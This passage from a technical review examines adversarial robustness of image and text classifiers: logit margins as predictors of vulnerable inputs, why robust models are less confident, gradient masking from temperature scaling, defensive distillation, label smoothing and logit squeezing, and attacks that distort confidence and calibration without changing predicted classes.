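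The distances FAB finds are only upper bounds, so some images counted as robust may not be. To check the distances, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This gives some support to the estimates at 8/255, but the check isn't fully independent because FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. It also doesn't validate the distances elsewhere.

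They measured margin consistency with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.74 means the two margins put 87% of pairs in the same order. The table leaves out two CIFAR-10 models for which the method failed. Its last column gives the share of robust images that the logit margin wrongly flags at the lowest cutoff that catches 95% of the vulnerable images.

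| Test | Models | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 1,000 images, but they suggest that the result isn't limited to small pictures.

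A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 still raises many false alarms. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, which had a robust accuracy of 67.7%, the detector wrongly flagged 17.9% of robust images. If 68 of every 100 images are robust and 32 are vulnerable, it flags about 43, of which about 30 are vulnerable and 12 or 13 are robust, and it misses one or two vulnerable ones. Ngnawé and colleagues propose using the detector to choose which images to test with a full attack or a formal check. It would be useful for that, but its result for any single image is not guaranteed to be correct.

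Margin consistency did not depend on how robust a model was. One CIFAR-100 model had a robust accuracy of 19% and a τ of 0.83, while the CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 67.7% had a τ of 0.73.

The ranking also reduces the computation needed to estimate robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images, chose the logit-margin cutoff that best reproduced the robust accuracy of that sample, and then counted the correctly classified images above the cutoff in the whole test set. For the models with high margin consistency, the resulting estimate was close to the robust accuracy measured by attacking all 10,000 images.

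### Where the logit margin fails

The logit margin was a poor guide to which images were vulnerable in two CIFAR-10 models. One had a τ of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.67, and the other had a τ of 0.43 and an AUROC of 0.83. In both models, a detector that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also wrongly flagged about 83% of the robust ones. The second model had a robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the comparison, so weak robustness doesn't explain the failure.

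Both models came from training methods that try to increase input margins directly. This may help explain their results, because such training could move images away from the boundary without a matching increase in their logit margins. But two models are too few to establish this, and a model trained with the first method for Euclidean distance had a τ of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.96.

Ngnawé and colleagues also replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, which accounts for unequal gaps between the classes' weights. The τ values rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. The main problem therefore seems to be that the earlier layers don't preserve the order of the images' distances to the boundary when they turn images into features.

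The original model's features still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues took 5,000 training images with estimated input margins, kept 1,000 for validation, and trained a small network to predict a "pseudo-margin" from those features.

| Model | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
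| First | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Second | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Second | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The pseudo-margin brought the second model close to the weaker models among the 17 successful ones, but the first model remained well behind. The pseudo-margin also requires access to the model's internal features, as well as attacks on several thousand images before the detector can run with little computation.

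Training for too long may also cause failure. If training continues well after the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, a state called neural collapse. Images at different distances from the boundary would then have nearly the same features and logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues raise this risk but do not test it.

### Logit margin or softmax confidence?

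With more than two classes, the logit margin and the maximum softmax probability can rank predictions differently, but they detect wrong predictions about equally well. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* compares the two scores on ordinary networks. The probability and the margin had AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.874 on convolutional networks with frozen ImageNet features, 0.891 and 0.895 on vision transformers, and 0.920 and 0.921 on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

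Detecting vulnerable predictions is a different task, since a correct prediction can be close to the boundary and a wrong one far from it. In Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments, detecting 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255 required a logit margin cutoff of 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 model. With ten classes, a margin of 1.20 can correspond to any confidence from 0.27 to 0.77, so ranking by confidence instead of margin could move an image far up or down the list. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, the cutoff was 11.04, which corresponds to a confidence of at least 0.9998.

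A prediction with 80% confidence would therefore count as robust in the first model, while one with 99.9% confidence would count as vulnerable in the second. The confidence level that suggests robustness has to be set separately for each model. For very confident predictions, the logit margin is also a more practical score than confidence, because single-precision arithmetic rounds confidence to exactly 1 for all margins above about 17.

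Like Ngnawé and colleagues, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a high correlation between logit margin and distance. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, they reported a correlation of 0.68 on CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the smallest change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. They offered this as evidence that the margin measures how hard an image is to classify, not as a test of adversarially trained models. The figure isn't directly comparable with the τ values. If it is an ordinary linear correlation and both quantities follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a τ of about 0.48, which is closer to the values for the two failures than to those for the other robust models.

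They use the margin mainly for calibration. Ordinary temperature scaling applies one temperature to every image, but on ImageNet they found that predictions with similar confidence needed different corrections. Those with high logit margins tended to be more underconfident. Their method therefore learns a function that sets each image's temperature from its margin.

The margin is a sensible input for this because it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. For a target confidence p above 0.5 and K classes, Guo and colleagues showed that the temperature T must satisfy

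m / log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)) ≤ T ≤ m / log(p / (1 − p))

With ten classes, a margin of 5 and a target confidence of 0.8, the temperature T must lie between 1.4 and 3.6. Knowing only the largest logit would not limit T. But because each image has its own temperature, the recalibrated confidences may not rank images in the same order as the original margins. A detector of vulnerable inputs should therefore use the original logits, unless someone has tested it on the recalibrated ones.

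### Testing predictions with mild changes

An alternative to reading the margin is to alter an image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests this idea with six mild operations: a 2-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score combines the share of operations that leave the predicted class unchanged with the average change in confidence.

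The score was worse than the clean softmax output at detecting wrong predictions. On the frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the maximum probability, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. This is because, among images with similar logit margins, the size of the logit shift barely separated correct predictions from wrong ones (AUROC 0.515). The shift was also almost unrelated to the margin, so the predictions that changed were mostly those with small margins to begin with. Testing predictions with mild changes therefore gave largely the same information as the margin.

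A prediction can change only if its logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the shift in the logits, so the margin alone can support a guarantee. The method applies the six operations to each of 1,000 unlabelled images and records √2 times the largest shift for each image. The 951st smallest of these values becomes the cutoff, and the method certifies a new image from the same source if its logit margin is larger than the cutoff. A certified image's prediction can change only if the image's own value exceeds the cutoff. The chance that a new image's value does so is at most 5%, so the chance that an image is certified and its prediction changes is also at most 5%.

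The rule held in all 84 runs, and the actual rate was never above 0.3%. At the 5% level, the rule certified 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10 (a collection of larger photographs in ten classes) but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

Certification covers only these six operations. An attacker chooses the worst change for each image, and attacks at 4/255 flip nearly every prediction of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that withstand most mild changes. So high confidence in an ordinary network can be good evidence that its predictions are stable under everyday changes without being evidence that they are robust to attack.

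Without an attacker, the mild changes helped mainly when the test images were already noisy. On these images, the networks' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on average, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring an image removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. However, a score combining consistency with confidence had to be trained on labelled noisy images to benefit much from this. When trained only on other kinds of corruption, the combined score improved detection on noisy images by just 0.002.

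### Choosing which images to attack during training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it attacks every training image repeatedly. If the logit margin identifies vulnerable images, training could concentrate on those. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked only a selected part of each training batch, using closeness to the decision boundary as one of two selection rules. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reported robustness comparable to or better than that of full adversarial training, with up to 50% less adversarial computation.

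Asante and colleagues compared margin selection with random selection and got less encouraging results. They also tested a stability score, which is the change in the logits when an image is altered, divided by the size of the alteration. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step attack for networks trained with 20% of each batch attacked, and for networks trained with full adversarial training. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

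| Collection | Random | Logit margin | Stability score | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.8% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 12.8% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.8% | 5.9% | 12.9% | 8.8% |

Selection by margin was no better than chance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, better than chance on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. It was also slow in the implementation tested, taking 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 minutes for attacking every image. The stability score did better than margin on all four datasets. But its advantage over full adversarial training was measured with only one gradient attack. The evidence would be more convincing with a test such as AutoAttack, which guards better against gradient masking.

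Asante and colleagues explain the result with a theorem that an input can have an arbitrarily large logit margin and an arbitrarily small loss while the logits change arbitrarily fast around it. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that margins rank inputs wrongly. Its proof uses a linear classifier with two classes, where margins always rank inputs correctly by distance to the boundary. A more direct explanation may be that the images nearest the boundary aren't always the most useful to train on. The margin-consistency results also concern test images in fully trained robust models, whereas selection has to work on training images while the model is still changing.

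Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to pathology in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, classifying 143 slides of lung tumours into five subtypes. Differences in staining, blur and tissue folds can push a slide towards the boundary between subtypes, so they treated slides with low logit margins as fragile and gave them more weight in training.

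The Kendall correlations reported as a measure of alignment between features and logits were 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Some alignment is built in because the last layer is linear, and the correlations don't establish that predictions for slides with low margins are easier to change by altering the image. Accuracy for the largest transformer rose from 92.0% to 95.2%, a difference of about five slides, but each figure has an uncertainty of roughly five percentage points. The gain also reflects other changes to the training, so it can't be credited to the margin weighting alone.

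## Are overconfident models easier to attack?

Comparisons of many models show that robust models are less confident on average. But experiments that deliberately change a model's confidence show that lowering it rarely makes the model robust. Ranking a single model's inputs by logit margin does not show whether confident models are easier to attack than less confident ones.

### Robust models are less confident

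*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from RobustBench, each with an ordinary model of the same architecture trained without adversarial examples or additional data. It reports the models' confidence in their predicted class on clean test images, on images altered by projected gradient descent, and on images altered by Squares, a black-box attack that makes random changes until the label flips or the budget runs out.

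For each model, they averaged confidence separately over correct and wrong predictions. They call the average over wrong predictions "overconfidence", which is not the usual meaning of the term.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary models were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and the robust models were generally less confident in both cases. Under the gradient attack, the ordinary models became more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. The Squares attack hardly affected the robust models' average confidence, but the ordinary models' average confidence varied a lot. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. The robust ImageNet models were also less overconfident, but there were only a few of them.

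Grabinski and colleagues also report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary models and 0.19 for the robust ones. These figures are not comparable with ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) values. A network that is right on nine images in ten and nearly always certain has an ECE of about 0.1, so 0.67 is too high for the usual ECE. The paper's formula includes an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent gives more weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the difference.

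A model can be less overconfident in Grabinski and colleagues' sense, meaning less confident when it is wrong, and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a robust model is right on 85% of images, with an average confidence of 0.70 when it is right and 0.40 when it is wrong. Its overall average confidence is about 0.66, so it is underconfident by almost 20 percentage points, even though its confidence on wrong predictions is well below an ordinary model's 0.80. The result that robust models are less overconfident is therefore consistent with Croce and colleagues' finding that they tend to be markedly underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues also note that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean data.

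Recent work has begun to treat calibration and robustness as separate goals. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, argue that researchers have rarely addressed underconfidence. They generate examples that expose it and train on both these and adversarial examples. *CalCErt* (2026), a method for medical image classifiers, certifies limits on miscalibration under attack, because an attack can leave a model's predictions correct while making its confidence far too high or too low.

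### What the comparison leaves open

The 71 pairs show a correlation between robustness and lower confidence, but adversarial training could produce both without either causing the other. Adversarial training makes a network classify altered images, which it often gets wrong. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the network reduces its loss by being less confident. Some of the robust models were also trained on data that their ordinary partners lacked.

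The comparison also included two counterexamples, ordinary CIFAR-10 models that had unusually low confidence without being robust. One normalised its features and final weights, and the other was an ensemble of three pretrained networks. Their robust counterparts also had low confidence, so the architecture seems to have mattered more than the training in these cases. Grabinski and colleagues found signs that activation functions and the layers that shrink an image's internal representation also affect confidence, though they had only one unusual model to examine for activation functions.

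*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) examined why adversarial training lowers confidence. For each image, the researchers applied the distance formula for a linear classifier, which divides the gap between the logits of the true class and a rival class by the sum of the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients.

Adversarial training reduced both parts of this fraction, but it reduced the gradient difference much more than the logit gap. Suppose the gap falls from 10 to 3 and the gradient difference falls from 1,000 to 60. With two classes, confidence drops from 0.99995 to 0.95, while the distance to the boundary grows from 0.01 to 0.05, or from about 2.6/255 to 13/255. The smaller gap alone would have brought the boundary closer, so the robustness comes from the smaller gradients.

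For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted that 55.0% of images would withstand a one-step attack at 8/255, and 56.2% did. It was much less accurate for an adversarially trained MNIST network, predicting 56.7% against a measured 95.3%. Even the CIFAR-10 result came from an easy test, because the formula assumes constant gradients and the attack took only one step. Under a 20-step attack, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 45.8%.

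### Changing only the temperature

The simplest way to test whether confidence causes vulnerability is to change the temperature of a trained model. This changes the model's confidence but not its decision boundary, so any change in measured robustness must come from how well the attack works.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran this test on text classifiers. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative and was right on 89.0% of unaltered reviews. TextFooler, an attack that changes individual words, reduced its accuracy to 17.8%. Lowering the temperature raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%, and its accuracy under the same attack rose to 54.4%.

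The attacker can undo this by fitting a new temperature on labelled reviews, using the rescaled model to search for adversarial texts, and submitting those texts to the original model. Accuracy fell back to its starting value of 17.8%.

A very high temperature also interfered with attacks. It reduced the average confidence to 50.00007%, barely above an even split between the two classes. Accuracy under DeepWordBug, which changes characters, rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Refitting the temperature in the usual way hardly helped the attacker, but choosing the temperature that made attacks most successful lowered accuracy to 22.0%. At both extremes of temperature, confidence hardly varies from one text to another, so the attacker learns little about which changes are working.

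Models can become this overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues tested an adversarial training method that normalises gradients, and the resulting classifier had an average confidence of 99.97%. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.5%, three times that of the ordinary classifier. Recalibrating the classifier reduced this to 18.4%, so almost none of the apparent gain was real.

### How extreme confidence hides the gradient

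A linear classifier with two classes shows how this kind of gradient masking arises. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 5 and the absolute values of the classifier's weights add up to 250. The boundary is 5/250 = 0.02 away, or about 5/255. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for each input value is that value's weight multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the true-class confidence. Here p is 0.993, so the multiplier is about −0.007. Projected gradient descent uses only the signs of the gradients, so it still works when they are this small.

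Lowering the temperature to 0.01 multiplies all the logits by 100. The margin becomes 500, and 1 − p is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero for every input value. The attack has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. It fails even though the boundary is still only 0.02 away.

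An attack on the logit margin avoids the problem because the margin's gradient is 100 times the original weights and doesn't contain the vanishing factor 1 − p. Moving each value against its weight lowers the margin by 25,000 per unit of distance, so the margin reaches zero at 500/25,000 = 0.02, the correct distance.

The loss that AutoAttack builds from logit differences also removes the effect of scale. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) defines it as

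−(true-class logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

When the first class is correct, logits of (3, 1, 0) and (300, 100, 0) both give a loss of −2/3. The loss rises to 0 at the decision boundary and becomes positive once the model is wrong. The formula needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced this kind of extreme confidence. The defender trains a network at a high softmax temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, but runs it at temperature 1 in use.

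In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that distillation reduced an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the drop to distillation reducing the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that distillation also worked against the one-step gradient attack.

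The evidence turned out to be weak because of the small gradients. Training divides the logits by 100, so the second network learns logits roughly 100 times larger than usual, and at temperature 1 they are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. In most cases, the probabilities of the wrong classes rounded to zero, and so did the gradients.

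In a shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), the same two researchers shrank the logits again and made two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack made the network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a class of the attacker's choice, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their new attacks, which work on the logits, succeeded on every image they tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10. These attacks needed changes about as small as those for undistilled networks, or only slightly larger, so distillation had hardly moved the decision boundary.

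Contrary to this explanation, dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the one-step gradient attack work on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

Gradient masking was common in other defences too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. The causes included vanishing gradients, operations with no usable gradient, and random behaviour at test time.

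### Label smoothing

Distillation makes a model more confident, while label smoothing makes it less confident. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the logit margin is log(0.82/0.02), or 3.7. At a smoothing level of 0.95, the targets are 0.145 and 0.095, and the margin that minimizes the loss falls to 0.42.

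Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that label smoothing generally improved robustness to four kinds of attack on several image datasets. Shafahi and colleagues found no benefit on MNIST when they used smoothing alone. At smoothing levels of 0.2 and 0.95, their networks correctly classified more than 99% of clean images but 0.00% of images under a 40-step attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Smoothing reduced the gradients, but it also reduced the logit gap enough to cancel the gain.

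Differences in attack strength also explain some of the disagreement. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that label smoothing disrupts most gradient-based attacks but doesn't give stable robustness, and that attacks can overcome the disruption by taking larger steps and restarting from different points. Adversarially trained models can have the same problem. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes an adversarial training method with label smoothing that masks gradients, which inflates the measured robustness.

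### Logit squeezing

Logit squeezing, introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) to discourage overconfidence, adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the training loss. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained networks with this penalty and random noise on the training images, and tested them against increasingly strong attacks. The standard attack used 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, from a single starting point. The strongest used 200 steps and 10,000 starting points on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 starting points on CIFAR-10. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

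| Training | MNIST, standard attack | MNIST, strongest attack | CIFAR-10, standard attack | CIFAR-10, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked more robust than adversarial training under the standard attack, but less robust under the strongest one. This happened because squeezing had given the loss many local peaks around each image, not because the softmax was saturated. An attack that climbs the nearest peak can stop before it reaches the decision boundary, so trying more starting points makes it more likely that one attempt will cross it.

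A loss based on logit margins does not solve this problem, because the margin can also have local peaks and dips. Shafahi and colleagues trained an MNIST network with nearly the same recipe, and its accuracy was 72.4% whether the attack used cross-entropy or the logit margin. Avoiding exact gradients was not enough either. SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs, left the squeezed MNIST network of Mosbach and colleagues with 54.1% accuracy, while the strongest gradient attack reduced it to 5.0%. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that squeezing can slightly improve robustness to gradient-free attacks, but such gains may only mean that those attacks are weak.

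The most promising result for lowering confidence came from Shafahi and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks with strong squeezing and noise. With perturbations of up to 8/255, one of these networks had 52.3% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy fell to 49.9% with nine restarts and to 40.9% with 1,000 steps. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under such strong attacks.

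They also looked for gradient masking. Without a limit on the change, the attack reduced accuracy to zero, as it should, and plots of the loss around eight images showed no obvious distortion. These checks are useful, but passing them does not prove that there is no masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list of five warning signs misses some cases. The 40.9% might not hold against an attack with thousands of restarts, given what happened to the squeezed MNIST network.

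Even if most of it did, lower confidence would not be the whole explanation. On MNIST, accuracy under the 40-step attack was 0.0% with label smoothing alone, about 11% with noise alone and 77% with both. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the noise extends the effect of smoothing to images slightly different from the training data, including adversarial examples. In their measurements, smoothing alone did not reduce the gradient difference enough to matter, but the combination reduced it sharply.

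### Does lowering confidence move the boundary?

Training a model to be less confident can move the decision boundary because it changes the weights, whereas changing the temperature of a finished model cannot. But the boundary gets further away only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the logit margins. Adversarial training achieves this, but label smoothing and logit squeezing did not on their own in the MNIST tests. Much of the robustness they seemed to add when combined with noise disappeared under stronger attacks.

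Robustness can also improve while the logits move further apart. Raina and colleagues trained the film-review classifier at a temperature of 200 and recalibrated it before the attack, so that extreme confidence could not hide its weaknesses. Its accuracy was 26.8% under TextFooler and 35.2% under DeepWordBug, compared with 18.8% and 21.1% for a classifier trained the same way at temperature 1. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was about one percentage point lower. They attribute the gain to wider gaps between the logits, which the network learns to produce to compensate for the high temperature. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) also report in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* that image classifiers trained at higher temperatures better withstand projected gradient descent. Defensive distillation used high training temperatures too, so such a gain is convincing only if it persists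 when the attacker rescales the logits.

Lower average confidence therefore goes with robustness in adversarially trained image models, but it does not reliably show which of two models is easier to attack. In the film-review tests, changing only a classifier's temperature made its average confidence 50%, 97% or almost 100%, while its decision boundary stayed the same.

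## Can an attacker change the confidence itself?

An attacker who can change an image can also change the classifier's confidence. The logit-margin tests described earlier measured confidence on clean images before attacking them. But a classifier in use may receive an image that someone has already altered, so its confidence is measured on the altered version.

If a linear classifier with two classes gives an image a score of 2, its confidence is 0.88. If changes of up to 8/255 can lower that score by as much as 10, the boundary is only 1.6/255 away. An attacker who stops just past the boundary gets a wrong prediction with a confidence barely above 0.5, but using the full 8/255 brings the score to −8 and the confidence in the wrong prediction to 0.9997. The clean image's small margin correctly indicated that it was vulnerable, but the altered image looks much safer because its margin is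 four times as large.

### Detecting attacks by low confidence

Many early attacks searched for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, so they produced images close to the decision boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie. This suggested that a system could recognise adversarial examples by their low confidence and refuse to classify them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, list eleven papers from 2017 and 2018 that tried to detect adversarial examples by various means, and note that Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that several detectors failed against attacks designed to evade them.

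To evade a detector based on confidence, an attacker can maximise the probability of whichever wrong class is easiest to raise. The standard attack only lowers the probability of the true class. With ten classes, it might reduce that probability to 0.01 and leave 0.11 on each of the other nine, and a detector would easily flag such low confidence.

Stutz and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks, with a threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03, or about 8/255, on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and CIFAR-10. Of the images that the attacker could get past the threshold at all, 100% on MNIST, 99.9% on SVHN and 100% on CIFAR-10 got past it with a wrong class. Low confidence may still expose a careless attack, but these results rule it out as a general defence.

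The attacker doesn't even need a real photograph. Starting from random noise, the attacks got past the threshold of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in 83% of cases, and past that of an adversarially trained one in 75%. (The same ability could make new data look like training data, which matters for membership inference.)

### Changing the confidence but not the class

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes a model's confidence without changing any predicted class. It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones. If a change to the input would flip the class, the attack makes that change smaller. In one example, a lender grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. If an attack makes the model most confident about applicants who will default,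 the lender can lose a lot of money while the model's accuracy stays the same.

The damage appears in selective prediction, where a system answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. For example, a CIFAR-10 network with an overall error rate of about 5% had a selective risk of about 0.5% when it answered only the 80% of images it was most confident about. Averaging the selective risk over all coverages gives a single measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

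For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attack raised this average from 7.0% to 43.7%, with changes of at most 0.005, or 1.3/255. Accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The attacker saw only the network's predicted labels and worked out the changes on ten other ResNet-50s. In another test, the attacker had full access to an EfficientNet that misclassified 22% of images. With the same limit on changes, almost all of the EfficientNet's 20% most confident predictions were wrong, so the attack had moved nearly all the mistakes to the top of the confidence ranking.

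Such small changes are enough because no image has to cross the decision boundary. The attack makes progress whenever a wrong prediction ends up with higher confidence than a correct one. But to know which predictions are wrong, the attacker needs the true labels or a second model accurate enough to replace them.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) measures how four attacks affect calibration: one lowers every confidence, one raises every confidence, one lowers it on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, and one moves each confidence towards a random target. All four keep the predicted class fixed. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

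| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Lower all confidences | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Raise all confidences | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Lower if correct, raise if wrong | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| Random targets | 51.4% | 55.8% |

Raising all confidences did little harm because the network was wrong on only 11.9% of images.

In theory, the third attack could do much more damage. With accuracy q and K classes, the worst case gives every wrong prediction a confidence of 1 and every correct prediction a confidence of 1/K, the lowest that the top class can have. The ECE is then

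(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

or 99.1% for this network. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their objective probably contributed too. It reduces the gap between the top two classes, and that gap can close at a confidence of about 0.5, long before all 100 classes are tied.

Confidence was also easier to lower than to raise. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence of about 90%, lowering it by ten percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by about as much took 36.5. Part of the gap arises because going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the log-odds by 2.4, while going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes them by only 0.8.

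### Why tests of robustness miss these attacks

Robust accuracy measures only whether the predicted class stays correct. If an attack lowers a linear classifier's score from 10 to 1, the confidence falls from 0.99995 to 0.73, but the prediction still counts as robust because the class is the same. A model could therefore have perfect robust accuracy against perturbations up to a given size, even if an attacker could use the same perturbations to change its confidence substantially.

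Detectors built for ordinary attacks also did worse against attacks on confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tested three on CIFAR-100 against a black-box attack. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.90 to 1.00 when the attack aimed to change the class, but only 0.55 to 0.89 when it aimed to maximise miscalibration.

Adversarial training helps to some extent. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) ran four versions of a label-preserving attack on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They measured calibration with a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that puts the same number of predictions in each bin.

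| Network | No attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary, 2/255 | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, 2/255 | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 20.7% | 25.6% |

The attacks changed the calibration error of the robust networks much less than that of the ordinary ones. But the robust CIFAR-10 network was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary one was under attack. One version of the attack, which raised confidence in the predicted class, reduced the robust networks' calibration error from 20.7% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0% to 0.9% on ImageNet. This fits the earlier finding that robust models tend to be underconfident.

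Recalibrating a model on clean data gives almost no protection. In tests by Obadinma and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 3.4% on clean images, but the most damaging attack raised it to 64.3%. Their defence, which maps low confidences to higher ones, limited the ECE under attack to 21.8%. This defence relies on the classifier usually being right, and it would make a poor classifier more overconfident.

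### Training for low confidence on altered images

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to stay confident in the true class throughout the permitted range of changes. Stutz and colleagues proposed teaching it to become unsure instead, so that a threshold could reject altered images. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, generates attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class. The training target for each altered image is a mixture:

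λ × (all probability on the true class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability on every class)

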